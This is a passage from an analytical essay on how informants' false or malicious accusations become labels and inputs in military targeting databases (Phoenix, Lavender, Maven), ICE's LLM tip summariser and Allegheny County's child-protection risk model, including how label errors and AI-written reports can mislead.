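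Any army that fights more will probably kill more civilians by accident, so a rise in civilian deaths does not prove that soldiers were faking results. Acemoglu and colleagues built a model to tell the two apart. In simplified form, an officer's superiors credit him with

*guerrillas killed + α × civilians killed.*

Here α is how easily he can pass civilians off as guerrillas. It runs from 0, where investigators detect every fake, to 1, where every fake succeeds, and it is higher where the courts are weaker. If soldiers killed civilians only by accident, weak courts would make all fighting more rewarding, because even accidental killings would earn credit, so guerrilla and civilian deaths should both rise. If soldiers killed civilians on purpose, weak courts should increase civilian deaths but not necessarily guerrilla deaths.

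The model also predicts that rewards have more effect on officers with more to gain. In Colombia these were the colonels, for whom promotion to general was difficult. Generals had previously commanded all the brigades, but the army was growing so fast that it had to put colonels in charge of some.

The researchers tested these predictions on half-yearly data from Colombian municipalities between 2000 and 2010. Their counts of both kinds of killing came from data that a Jesuit research centre had compiled from press articles and reports by organisations on the ground, especially the clergy, so they did not have to rely on the army's figures. They measured the weakness of local courts by the share of complaints against public officials that concerned the judiciary in the late 1990s. They compared how killings changed during the reward period, which they dated from 2003 to 2008, in places with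 more or fewer colonels and with weaker or stronger courts. The comparison controlled for permanent differences between municipalities and for changes that affected the whole country at once.

False positives and guerrilla deaths both rose more where colonels were in command, but only false positives rose more where courts were weak, which suggests deliberate murder. The estimates imply that taking colonels out of command would have reduced false positives by about 6.5 per cent, and that bringing all local courts up to the standard of the best would have reduced them by 6.5 to 8.8 per cent. Each change would have altered the number of guerrillas killed by only about 1 per cent.

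These effects look small because the method cannot measure the rewards' nationwide effect. The raw averages give a better idea of the scale. False-positive incidents rose from an average of 0.005 per municipality per half-year before 2003 to 0.057 afterwards, while incidents in which troops killed real rebels stayed at about 0.21. Acemoglu and colleagues caution that their estimates are not strictly causal, because something else may have changed in the colonels' municipalities at the same time. But they found no sign that these municipalities were already following a different trend before 2003. The differences also faded after 2008, when the murder of 22 men from Soacha, a suburb of Bogotá, caused a scandal and the government withdrew the incentives.

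The colonel of one brigade had set killing quotas and wanted to top the army's ranking, and the head of one of its units later confessed to 57 false positives. A general took over the brigade in November 2007 and began to investigate. In his first year, its reported killings fell from 181 to 60. The brigade may also have stopped pursuing some real guerrillas, so the drop of 121 can't be taken as the number of false positives.

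The soldiers may also have damaged the courts that were supposed to check them. Complaints about the judiciary made up a growing share of all complaints in municipalities under colonels. This result is less certain than the others because some estimates also show differences before the rewards began. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, reports "no discernible improvement in overall security" in those areas.

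Estimates of the number of victims vary widely. The Jesuit centre recorded 1,513 between 1988 and 2011, and the UN human rights office suggested there may have been as many as 5,000. In 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the tribunal that Colombia created under its 2016 peace agreement, put the number at 6,402 or more for 2002 to 2008 alone.

Training data drawn from the army's records would have included thousands of murdered civilians labelled as guerrillas. Because soldiers chose people on the margins of society, a model trained on those records could have learned to associate homelessness or a petty criminal record with membership of an armed group. According to work cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, the defence ministry's figures implied that more than 50,000 guerrillas had been killed, captured or demobilised between 2002 and 2007, when the guerrillas were thought to have about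 15,000 members. Comparing totals in this way can reveal that a database contains many false entries, but not which entries are false.

### Known cases and the missing rate

The public knows about these four cases because someone could expose them. The detainees at Guantánamo had lawyers, and Galmudug had a government. The Afghan president and the United Nations became involved in the Azizabad case, and Soacha is next to Colombia's capital. A family that loses a son to a false report in a remote village may have nobody to take up its case. False reports that shield a guilty person are even less likely to be exposed.

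Exposed cases therefore cannot show how common false reports are. If journalists uncover ten false reports in a war, the true total could be 50 or 500. Calculating a rate would also require the number of all reports the army received, including accurate ones, which armies seldom publish. Evidence from Colombia suggests how many cases can stay hidden. The Jesuit centre collected its data carefully and over a longer period, yet it recorded fewer than a quarter as many victims as the tribunal later counted.

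Known cases can also make informants look worse than they were. An army that has killed the wrong people may prefer to say that someone misled it, and a government may prefer to blame a local feud rather than an ally. Galmudug's officials had as much reason to accuse Puntland over the Galkayo strike as Puntland had to deceive the Americans. The Azizabad and Galkayo cases both remain in dispute, so neither is a proven example of an informant lying.

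To estimate fairly how often reports are false, investigators would need to draw a random sample of all the reports an agency received and examine each one equally thoroughly, whether or not anyone had complained. The records of the Phoenix Program in Vietnam cover far more people than a handful of scandals do, but they often show only whom the programme suspected, not whether the suspicion was correct.

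The same selection affects any model trained on such records. Officials correct the entries that someone has challenged, so the Galkayo militiamen may no longer be labeled al-Shabaab fighters while a homeless man in rural Colombia is still listed as a guerrilla. If engineers then test the model against the corrected records, a low score for that man will look like a mistake.

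## How informants' reports become entries in military target lists

Before a model learns from an informant's report, several people shorten it. Suppose a shopkeeper in a war zone tells an army interviewer that, according to his cousin, the mechanic's son carried boxes for the insurgents once or twice last winter. He doesn't know what was in them. He also mentions that the mechanic owes him money. The interviewer writes, "Source reports that the mechanic's son has transported supplies for the insurgents." This leaves out the cousin, the debt, the doubt about the boxes, and how often the son helped and when. A clerk then fills in a form with one space for the suspect's role and another for the type of source, and enters "logistics" and "informer". Finally, an engineer who needs examples of insurgents gives everyone on the list the label 1.

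These people had sensible reasons to leave details out, since interviewers can't write down everything and fixed codes let officers search and count thousands of suspects. But the mechanic's son now has the same label as a man whom three witnesses saw firing on a checkpoint. An analyst who later wondered about the shopkeeper's motives would have to find the interviewer's notes, and the debt may not be in them.

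### The Phoenix Program's computerised list

Armies seldom release records that show these steps in a real programme. The Phoenix Program in Vietnam is an exception, because the United States preserved its computerised list of suspects, the National Police Infrastructure Analysis Subsystem II (NPIASS-II). Douglass (2015), in *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*, studied the list and the coding instructions for an earlier version. The list covers July 1970 to December 1972 and has up to 45 attributes, such as job, sex and party membership, for each of 73,712 suspects. Phoenix did not use the list to train a model, but a risk model could be trained on this kind of table.

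Staff at district and province intelligence centres supplied the information. A typical district team included village and hamlet chiefs, police chiefs and militia platoon leaders. Trained clerks converted the dossiers and after-action reports into standard codes, which went to the programme's directorate and then to the national police data centre. Staff there punched the codes onto cards and loaded them into an IBM mainframe. A village chief might know who belonged to the Vietcong far better than an American adviser did, but he might also have enemies in the village, and someone reading the codes could not tell whether he did.

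The clerks used one worksheet for suspects still at large and another for people who had defected or whom government forces had already killed or captured. Douglass compares the first group's "biographical records" to a growing wish list. The programme called all three outcomes in the second group "neutralisation". Neutralisation records make up 48,074 of the entries, or 65 per cent, so most people entered the database only after they had been killed or captured or had defected. Many of the reports came from the forces that had killed or captured the people. Douglass notes that some units found their suspects during ordinary fighting and reported them to the intelligence centres afterwards, and that the programme may have claimed credit for people who died in battle.

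For each neutralisation, clerks recorded on the worksheet how the authorities had identified the person. Agents and informers identified 16,296 people, about a third of the total and more than any other source. Government forces killed roughly 6,000 of them (37 per cent). Another 11,633 people had reportedly confessed, 9,942 matched an intelligence chart of the enemy's organisation, and captured documents identified 4,428. For 7,249 people the clerks chose "other" and explained the source by hand on the back of the worksheet, but nobody copied those explanations into the database.

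The single code "Agent/informer" covers both salaried agents and neighbours with a grudge, and none of the 45 attributes identifies the informer. A researcher therefore cannot tell whether 50 informers named 50 people or one informer named them all.

The code is also of limited use for tracing an accusation, because it records how the authorities identified a person when they killed or caught him, possibly long after someone first accused him. If the person was new to the authorities, the same informer may have both accused and identified him. But more than half of the people killed or captured were already on a blacklist, and the database does not show whose reports put them on it.

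Douglass matched one entry to a declassified interrogation report. To Van Xiem, a Communist Party official from North Vietnam, defected on 21 March 1971, and the clerks entered him in the database four days later. Interrogators in Saigon questioned him that July and produced a 30-page report. It attributed his defection to hardship, short rations and the government's almost complete control of his province, and it gave details of 52 other people. The database has codes for Xiem's job and his confession, but no place for his reasons and no link from him to the 52. A recent defector has good reason to seem useful. If clerks later entered some of those 52 people, their records would not show that the accusations all came from one defector.

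The database as a whole does not look invented. Douglass found that suspects with similar jobs tended to have similar characteristics and similar fates. Members of guerrilla units, for example, were more likely to die, while people who carried messages and supplies were more likely to be captured. He remarks that if anyone faked the data, they did it consistently. This is good evidence that the clerks did not fill in worksheets at random, but weaker evidence against false accusations, because a villager who wants a rival arrested will accuse him of something believable.

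### How blank answers became "No"

From the beginning of 1971 the programme also graded its evidence, with a single yes-or-no field recording whether a suspect was "confirmed". Confirmation usually required three independent sources, but one "irrefutable" source could be enough. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, acknowledged that they did not know what counted as a source or how the programme judged independence. Three villagers repeating the same rumour might have been enough to confirm a suspect.

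Kalyvas and Kocher compared what happened to confirmed and unconfirmed suspects from January 1971 onwards:

| Outcome | Confirmed | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 366 (4.5%) | 10,341 (20.3%) |
| Captured | 109 (1.3%) | 16,392 (32.2%) |
| Defected | 17 (0.2%) | 7,801 (15.3%) |
| Still at large | 7,587 (93.9%) | 16,355 (32.1%) |
| Total | 8,079 | 50,889 |

The people with the least evidence against them seemed to be in the most danger. Kalyvas and Kocher's plausible explanation was that innocent people, unlike real agents, had no organisation to hide them and often saw no reason to run. They quoted a Greek villager who remembered a German raid during the Second World War. The partisans' helpers had been sleeping outside the village, so the Germans caught the men who had stayed at home because they thought they had nothing to fear.

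Kalyvas and Kocher then used the table to estimate how many of Phoenix's victims were innocent. The odds of being killed or captured, rather than remaining at large, were about 26 times as high for unconfirmed suspects as for confirmed ones. They assumed that the odds of being innocent differed between the two groups by the same factor, and concluded that Phoenix had harmed many civilians for every real member of the Vietcong.

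But the pattern came from a file conversion error. The "confirmed" field belonged to the worksheet for suspects at large. The original computer stored the answer as a 1 or a 0, so records from the other worksheet, which had no answer, also held a 0. When someone later converted the file to a modern format, every 0 became "No". All 48,074 neutralisation records then appeared to describe unconfirmed suspects, although the database did not record whether those people had met the standard. Kalyvas and Kocher had in effect compared suspects at large with a group who were mostly already dead, in custody or on the government's side.

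Douglass noticed the problem by studying the gaps in the database, where nearly half the cells are empty. He ran an algorithm that grouped suspects by which attributes were missing, and it separated the records from the two worksheets, a division the codebook did not mention. He also trained a model to distinguish real records from scrambled ones, to see which attributes depended on each other. "Confirmed" was linked to administrative details such as where a dossier was kept, and had little connection with what happened to the suspect.

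The published totals allow a rough check. Clerks created 25,638 biographical records, and 23,943 suspects were still at large at the end, so about 1,700 people with these records had been killed or captured or had defected. If those 1,700 include all 492 confirmed suspects who were killed or captured or who defected, the rate was 6.1 per cent for confirmed suspects and 6.9 per cent for unconfirmed suspects with biographical records, and the gap almost disappears. These percentages are not a finding about Phoenix, because Douglass suspects that some of the updated records are coding errors and thinks the database cannot support the comparison at all.

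The correction also affects Kalyvas and Kocher's *Fog of War*, which reports that fewer than 3 per cent of those killed had met the programme's standard of proof. That figure appears to rest on the same database field, so it is not good evidence that Phoenix ignored its own standard. The programme may still have killed a great many innocent people, but the database cannot show how many.

An engineer who distrusted the full list could easily repeat the mistake by training a model only on the "confirmed" field, with "Yes" meaning member and "No" meaning non-member. The model would then learn from tens of thousands of labels that nobody had assigned. Xiem, for example, had been a full party member since 1951 and had confessed, but the converted file would label him a non-member because his was a neutralisation record.

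### Lavender and its "known operatives"

Israel's Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The investigation, carried out with the magazine's sister publication Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said the army trained Lavender on information about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and lists features that could raise a score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

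Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) discusses a 2023 talk in which the unit's head of data science described either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which engineers start with a list of people they believe to be members of a group and a much larger unlabelled population. The model learns which characteristics are common on the list and searches for them in everyone else. According to Human Rights Watch, the list contained people the military *suspected* of belonging to an armed group, which may be a lower standard than "known".

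In the town with the smuggling ring, the police had also labelled 160 people "not a member", which kept down the scores of similar people. A purely positive-unlabelled system has no such labels. If an informant gets a rival added to the list and a witness later clears him, the army can only take him off the list. The system then treats him as unlabelled, like someone about whom the army knows nothing.

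Even the type of learning is uncertain. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, the legal scholar Emelie Andersin describes Lavender as a supervised system, which would learn only from labelled examples. She writes that such systems are only as reliable as their labels. The same is true of the list in a positive-unlabelled system.

### The 10 per cent error rate

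According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then gave officers general approval to use its lists, about two weeks into the war. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. If one in ten was wrong, 3,700 had no such link.

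That calculation is less reliable than it looks because the check measured the error rate at whatever threshold the army was using at the time. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said they attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran out of targets. Suppose a strict threshold flags 20,000 people, 10 per cent of them wrongly, and lowering it adds 17,000 people with weaker scores, 30 per cent of them wrongly. The number of errors would rise from 2,000 to 7,100, and the overall error rate from 10 to 19 per cent. These figures are invented, but if the scores are at all informative, people with lower scores will generally include a higher proportion of mistakes.

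The result also depends on how the staff decided who was really a militant. If they looked people up in the army's existing files, a man listed there because a business rival had falsely reported him would count as a correct identification by Lavender. The check would then find cases where the model's output differed from the files, but not cases where both were wrong for the same reason. The officers' account leaves unclear what evidence the staff used, so the 10 per cent may include some errors of this kind or none.

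What counts as an error depends on how a militant is defined. One officer asked whether someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or who had left it years ago, was an operative. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term loosely and trained the system on data that included civil defence workers, whose jobs include rescuing people after air strikes. He said the team also used data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants.

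A wider definition also changes the scores of people who are not on the list. Suppose the army has a list of 1,000 fighters, of whom 50 regularly phone an ambulance dispatcher, and adds 250 civil defence workers, who all do. The share of listed people who phone the dispatcher rises from 5 to 24 per cent. If few people in the general population make such calls, the model will now treat them as a strong sign of militancy, and nurses and ambulance drivers will get higher scores. The source said that training Lavender on civil defence workers made it more likely to select civilians by mistake.

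The army could also widen the definition of an operative when it used the scores. B. said that officers sometimes did this, and that Lavender then began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. A check using the broader definition would count these people as correct results, so the measured error rate could stay at 10 per cent, or even fall, while the number of civilians on the list rose.

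An informant's report can produce a misleading entry even when the informant is honest. A neighbour may tell an interviewer that a man "works for Hamas", meaning that he drives an ambulance for the Hamas-run government. If the form has only one code for people who work for Hamas, the training data will not record what the man does, even if the interviewer asked.

### The Israeli army's account

Israel's armed forces reject much of this. The IDF (2024), in an account last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. It denies that Lavender selects targets or is a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. Under the army's rules, an analyst must independently examine the intelligence and identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander must decide whether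 to strike. A person's presence in the database cannot be the only basis for calling him a terrorist.

The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that, for alleged junior militants, nobody had to examine the raw intelligence or ask why Lavender had chosen the person. B. spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army's account and the officers' may partly concern different things, since the army sets out its procedures and the officers describe what people did in the first weeks of a war. But the army also told the magazine that every case required an independent examination. If that statement refers to actual practice, the officers' testimony directly contradicts it.

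The disagreement matters because the kind of check affects whether a false report is caught. An analyst who opens the file might notice that the whole case against a man comes from one informant, or that the informant's family is feuding with his, but an officer who only listens to check whether a voice is male will not.

The army's account contains more about informants than the journalists' account does. The IDF lists human sources among the intelligence it may use to identify targets, along with intercepted communications, aerial images, captured documents and public information. It also says that its tools draw on sources that analysts have already "gathered, assessed, and categorized". An informant's accusation could plausibly become a label when an analyst categorizes it. But the list covers the army's targeting intelligence in general and does not show which of these sources go into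 Lavender.

Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, goes slightly further by presenting the same list as the sources behind Lavender's recommendations. She also writes that outsiders don't know exactly what data Lavender uses and that accounts of it are hard to verify. No public document shows how, if at all, reports from human sources enter Lavender's training data. Such reports may have helped put people on the original list of operatives, they may supply features for the model, or the army may keep them out of the model and show them only to analysts.

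### What goes into Maven

Maven, the American military's targeting system, initially worked with images. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, describes its two main parts. One is a set of computer-vision models, trained on drone video and other images, that detect things such as vehicles and people. The other is a platform built by Palantir that combines data from drones, radar, satellites and text.

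Image-recognition models depend far less on informants than systems that rate people do. To teach a model to recognize trucks, someone marks the trucks in thousands of pictures. No villager with a grudge is involved in that work. The person marking the pictures may mistake a bus for a truck, and others can correct the mistake by looking at the same picture, but nobody can tell from a man's photograph whether he is a secret member of an armed group.

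Correctly detecting a vehicle does not reveal who is inside it. Shabibi describes an attack in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that the American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and badly injured a third, known as Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If Barakat was telling the truth, the personnel misjudged who was in a vehicle that the model had correctly detected. An informant could influence the judgement about who is in a vehicle without changing the model's output. An informant may have influenced such a judgement in the strike near Galkayo, more than a year before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017.

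The platform is a more likely route for informants' reports because it takes in text. Shabibi does not specify whose text, so it could include reports from human sources or consist only of messages from the military's own units.

### Language models that rewrite intelligence

A language model can now do some of the summarising that interviewers and clerks used to do. By early 2026, American commands around the world were using Claude, Anthropic's language model, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) mentions media reports that Claude was used in operations against leaders in Venezuela and Iran. Neither fact shows that anyone used it to summarise informants' reports.

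Osiris, developed by the CIA, is an example of a more limited arrangement. It writes summaries with notes on its sources and lets analysts ask further questions. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts were using it, but only on unclassified, public or commercially available material. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told the magazine that analysts had to be able to mark with certainty where information came from. That is harder when the source is an informant, because a summary that identifies him may put his life at risk.

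A case from the war with Iran shows how a language model can add false information to an official report. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynet's summary of their story, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined it with public sources and intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

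Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look. They called off the operation after finding the mistake, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also reported. This account comes from four anonymous sources, and CNN, where Lillis and Cohen work, could not find out what the ship was actually carrying.

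None of the inputs in these accounts came from an informant, so the case is evidence only about the rewriting. The second use of AI, which is more relevant here, added no new facts but made a chatbot's guess look like the work of an analyst who had followed the usual procedure. If an officer asked a language model to turn the notes from the shopkeeper's interview into a standard report, the model might leave out the cousin and the debt, as a hurried officer might. It might also keep them if the officer asked for them or the format had a place for them.

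Readers may be less likely to notice what is missing. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton business school research that found people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The study did not test intelligence officers, who may be more suspicious than most people when reading informants' reports. But an officer adding the mechanic's son to a list of thousands has much less reason to go back to the original notes than the officials who checked the cargo report when they were about to board a Chinese ship.

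## How accusations enter immigration, child protection and police systems

Civil agencies have published more than armies have about how they handle accusations. A tip to the US immigration authorities opens a case. In Pittsburgh, a call to the child-protection hotline can also open a case, and it becomes an input to a risk model. For about two years, a call could also count as the outcome that the model was trained to predict. A police officer's note that someone belongs to a gang can become a label that other agencies rely on.

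A report is unfounded if investigators find too little evidence to support it, though many unfounded reports are made in good faith. A report is knowingly false if the informant knew it was untrue, and malicious if the informant wanted to hurt someone.

### A language model on the immigration tip line

U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has run a tip line from Williston, Vermont, since 2003. According to the local news site VTDigger, the agency set it up to catch child predators, but by 2018 it took reports of violations of more than 400 federal laws. The line received 129,890 calls in the 2016 fiscal year and 165,285 the next year. Tompkins, a reporter for the Vermont newspaper Seven Days, puts the more recent average at over 15,000 calls a month.

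People can also submit tips to ICE through a web form. ICE's *Supporting Statement A*, filed in December 2025 to get the form approved, estimates that it will bring in 515,358 tips a year. The agency's previous estimate of the total time people spend on the form implies about 194,000 tips a year, if each took the same 11 minutes. ICE therefore expects far more tips than before, but both figures are forecasts for a paperwork rule, not counts of tips received.

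Some of the tips ICE receives come from other officials. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) explains that more police officers were sending tips, so the agency added fields to its tip form for details such as a person's identification numbers. An officer may be passing on what an angry husband said, and the tip will then appear to come from the police.

Since 2 May 2025, a large language model has processed tips submitted to ICE online before analysts review them. According to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's public inventory of its AI systems, the model writes a short English summary of each tip, whatever language the informant used, and recommends a case category from a fixed list. ICE bought the system from Palantir. It runs on commercially available models with no further training on the agency's data. DHS expects the system to help staff find urgent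 tips sooner and understand the gist of each one before reading the details.

Analysts then search immigration and police databases for the person named, write a report and send it to the local office responsible. Tips about fraudulent applications for visas and other benefits go to a separate agency, which does its own checks. An accusation on this route is a tip, and its text is also an input to the sorting model, which does not give the accused person a risk score.

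DHS lists the tool as "not high-impact". FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) explains that federal rules reserve the "high-impact" label, which requires extra safeguards, for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The department can argue that a summary and a suggested category do not meet that test, since an analyst still has to investigate the tip.

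The strength of that argument depends on how much time staff have. In its filing, ICE assumes 30 minutes of work per tip. But Tompkins found contracting documents in which ICE sought 100 more tip line workers, each to process at least 80 web tips and 18 phone tips per shift. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves under five minutes per tip. The two figures may describe different jobs, with contractors sorting the tips and analysts researching the ones that remain. Even so, a worker with five minutes per tip has good reason to rely on the summary.

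The Department of Homeland Security's inventory gives outsiders little help in judging whether a summary is faithful to the original tip. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, found that more than 80 per cent of the risk-management fields appeared to be empty across all the department's entries. A useful test would count how often summaries omit doubts or signs of a grudge that were in the original tip.

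### What people who report immigrants want

The Department of Homeland Security has invited reports from people with a great deal at stake. Marcus reports in *Homeland Security urges Americans to report former lovers to ICE* that the department posted a link to the tip line on X while encouraging Americans to report abusive former partners. A woman whose violent ex-husband has overstayed his visa may welcome this, but a violent man whose wife has just left him can use the same link and claim to be the victim.

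Personal quarrels prompt some tips to ICE. VTDigger reviewed descriptions of calls to the agency's tip line. One man said he was reporting his former girlfriend because she had taken advantage of him. A woman who had known about her estranged husband's immigration status for years reported him while they were fighting over property. Other callers had no such quarrel. One restaurant worker objected to sharing his earnings with colleagues who he said were working illegally. An ICE spokesman told VTDigger that such information "could come in", and that analysts passed tips to investigators only if there was enough indication of a crime.

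None of this shows that the callers lied. The former girlfriend may well have been in the country illegally, which would make the report true even though it was malicious.

A second ICE hotline, called VOICE, opened in 2017 to help victims of crimes committed by immigrants. Splinter's *This Is What It Looks Like* analysed its call logs and found people reporting ex-wives, in-laws and, in one case, an employee allegedly planning to open a rival dance studio. Several callers wanted to report someone who had accused them of domestic violence. They said the accuser had invented the abuse to get a visa or asylum. Someone reading the log entry could not tell whether such a caller was an innocent person defending himself or an abuser trying to get his victim deported.

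VOICE handled 1,940 calls in its first two weeks, most of them pranks. In 66 calls, staff matched a suspect the caller mentioned to the department's database. In 137 others, the caller reported someone who was not in it. Those callers were not necessarily lying, because the database may lack people who are in the country legally and people the department has never encountered. One caller described her granddaughter's partner as a sex offender, but Splinter found no registered sex offender at the address. The caller may have invented the claim, repeated gossip or given the wrong address.

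ICE told Splinter that it did not use victims' personal information to develop leads for immigration enforcement. That statement does not cover information about the people whom callers accused. According to the logs, staff often referred callers to the main tip line and in several cases passed details to a field office themselves.

Suncoast Searchlight's *Florida residents use FDLE immigration tip line to report neighbors, acquaintances* (2026) examined 17 tips to a Florida state line meant for reporting police forces that failed to enforce immigration policy. Three of the tips seemed to concern personal quarrels. In another, a person accused a spouse of bigamy and of seeking legal status by fraud, and asked the state to consider deporting her.

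Like the exposed wartime cases, these collections cannot show how common malicious or knowingly false reports are. Other tips have led to serious criminals. According to an older ICE article, calls to the agency's tip line helped break up a smuggling ring in Texas that was holding migrants for ransom.

The clearest stories of fabrication come from the Tahirih Justice Center (2022), which gives legal help to immigrant women fleeing violence. One man planted drugs in his wife's car, then smashed her tail light so that the police would stop her. Another set fire to his own home and told the fire service that his wife had done it, and she spent weeks in jail. The organisation opposes the tip form, and it gives no names, so outsiders cannot check the stories. Both men deceived a local service and did not need the tip line.

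A call to the police can lead to immigration detention. *These Women Were Trying to Escape Domestic Abuse. ICE Detained Them Instead* (Sanchez, Clark and Maillard, 2026) describes women held at a detention centre in Michigan after their partners had called the police. One of them, a Cuban immigrant named Leya, said her boyfriend had given her a black eye and that police had once arrested him on suspicion of abuse. After he called 911, ICE detained her and separated her from the daughter she was nursing. If her account is right, his call could lead to her detention without his having to convince ICE of anything, because it brought her to the attention of officials who could detain her over her immigration status.

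### When a database confirms a malicious tip

Because abusers may inform on their victims, American law bars immigration officials from finding someone deportable using information that comes solely from a spouse who has battered that person, or from certain other abusers. The *Comment in Response to the DHS/ICE Notice of Revision* (2023) by ILRC, a legal organisation that supports immigrants, quotes DHS guidance that staff should treat such information as "inherently suspect". Tahirih Justice Center quotes another passage of the department's guidance, which warns that abusers often allege a fraudulent marriage to take revenge or keep control.

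In January 2025, ICE stopped requiring officers to look for signs that a person they encountered was the victim of a crime. *Interim Guidance on Civil Immigration Enforcement Actions*, issued by Vitello, then the agency's acting director, still required officers to corroborate an abuser's information independently. But an officer who does not look for signs of victimization may never learn that the informant is an abuser.

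The form makes this harder because informants can leave out their names. ILRC also complains that the form mentions possible payment near the top but puts the warning against false information at the end. ICE says it has authority to pay for information but that a tip does not guarantee payment. Under earlier ICE guidance, staff would generally not act on an anonymous tip against a known crime victim unless there were special circumstances.

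Some accusations are also easier to corroborate than others. Suppose a man anonymously reports that his wife overstayed her visa, that she married him only for her papers and that she belongs to a gang. An analyst can confirm the overstay from government records in minutes. The records independently support the first claim and make the informant look well informed. But they provide almost no evidence for the other two claims, because any husband would know his wife's visa history whether or not he was lying about the rest.

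### Why cleaner training data would not help

A false tip to ICE enters the language model as an input, like the fish dealer's call about the phone number. The model was trained on public data before ICE began using it, so deleting old false tips would not change how it summarises new ones.

A model that summarizes a tip accurately will repeat any false accusation in it. If an informant falsely describes his former girlfriend as a courier for a drug gang, the model will write that she is allegedly a courier and suggest the matching category. The wording of the tip may not reveal that he made it up. Retraining the model on verified cases might help it identify which kinds of tip tend to be false, but it would still have no information about what this woman actually did.

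An informant can influence how urgent a tip appears through his choice of words. He may do this without knowing that a model will read the tip, because anyone who wants a quick response has reason to make an accusation sound serious. Suppose 1,000 tips arrive in a day. Eighty of them honestly describe something urgent, and 46 of the other 920 contain an invented detail that makes them sound urgent. A model that sorts every tip correctly by its wording will mark 126 as urgent, more than a third of them because of a lie. If staff can deal with only 100 urgent tips, 26 will have to wait, probably including some of the honest ones.

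ICE could ask the model to flag signs of doubt or a quarrel, but the published description mentions only the summary and the category.

Tips could still affect a trained model later if ICE recorded what its officers found and used those records as labels. The agency already has one risk model, the "Hurricane Score", which predicts whether people it monitors outside detention will miss required check-ins. Hendrix's description does not connect that score to the tip line.

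### Calls that Allegheny County counted as outcomes

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, gives hotline reports a much larger role. When someone calls about a child, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 the screener has also seen a score from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from county records about the people involved. Rhema Vaithianathan, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and their colleagues developed the tool and explained its design in a 2017 report, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*.

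Many callers are teachers, doctors and police officers, who must by law report suspected abuse. They may face penalties if they stay silent, so they too have an interest in passing on even a weak suspicion. Relatives, neighbours, landlords and former partners also call. A parent fighting for custody may gain a great deal if an investigator records concerns about the other parent.

Without the call, there is no case and no score. The call also becomes an input to the model the next time someone reports the family. The county keeps records of referrals it decided not to investigate, so a caller can add to a family's history even if nobody believed him.

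In the first version, a call could also count as an outcome that a model learned to predict. One of that version's two models predicted whether a child whose case the county investigated would be removed from home within two years. The other predicted whether someone would again refer a child whose case the county did not investigate, also within two years.

Suppose a father calls in January to say that his former wife neglects their son, and the screener sees no reason to investigate. In June he calls again with the same story. In the data for the second model, the January referral now has a positive outcome because another referral followed, even though the father made both referrals and nobody has visited the boy.

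Suppose the county declined to investigate 200 similar single-parent families. People with real concerns call again about 60 of them, and angry former partners call again about another 40. The former partners' calls raise the recorded outcome rate from 30 to 50 per cent. A model trained on these records will give higher scores to other single parents, including those whose former partners have never made a report.

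Each of these labels correctly records that a second call took place, so an engineer checking them for mistakes would find none. The problem is treating a second call as a sign of danger to the child. The designers had few alternatives for these children, because the county had not investigated them and so had no findings. The county could count second calls, and they often did reflect a real problem that the screener had missed. Virginia Eubanks objected in her book *Automating Inequality* (2018) that people sometimes call such hotlines out of spite.

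The developers dropped the second model when they introduced a new version in late 2018, and kept removal from home as the outcome to predict. A caller cannot cause a removal alone, since it takes caseworkers and a court to place a child in foster care. But the model still used earlier referrals as inputs, so a run of malicious calls could affect a family's score. How much would depend on the weight the model gave those calls and on the rest of the family's records.

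The county has always said that the tool only supports its staff. Screeners can disagree with the score, and supervisors can overrule the requirement to investigate families who score very high. The investigators who visit the family do not see the score, which reduces the risk that it will influence their findings.

### How many reports to child protection are lies

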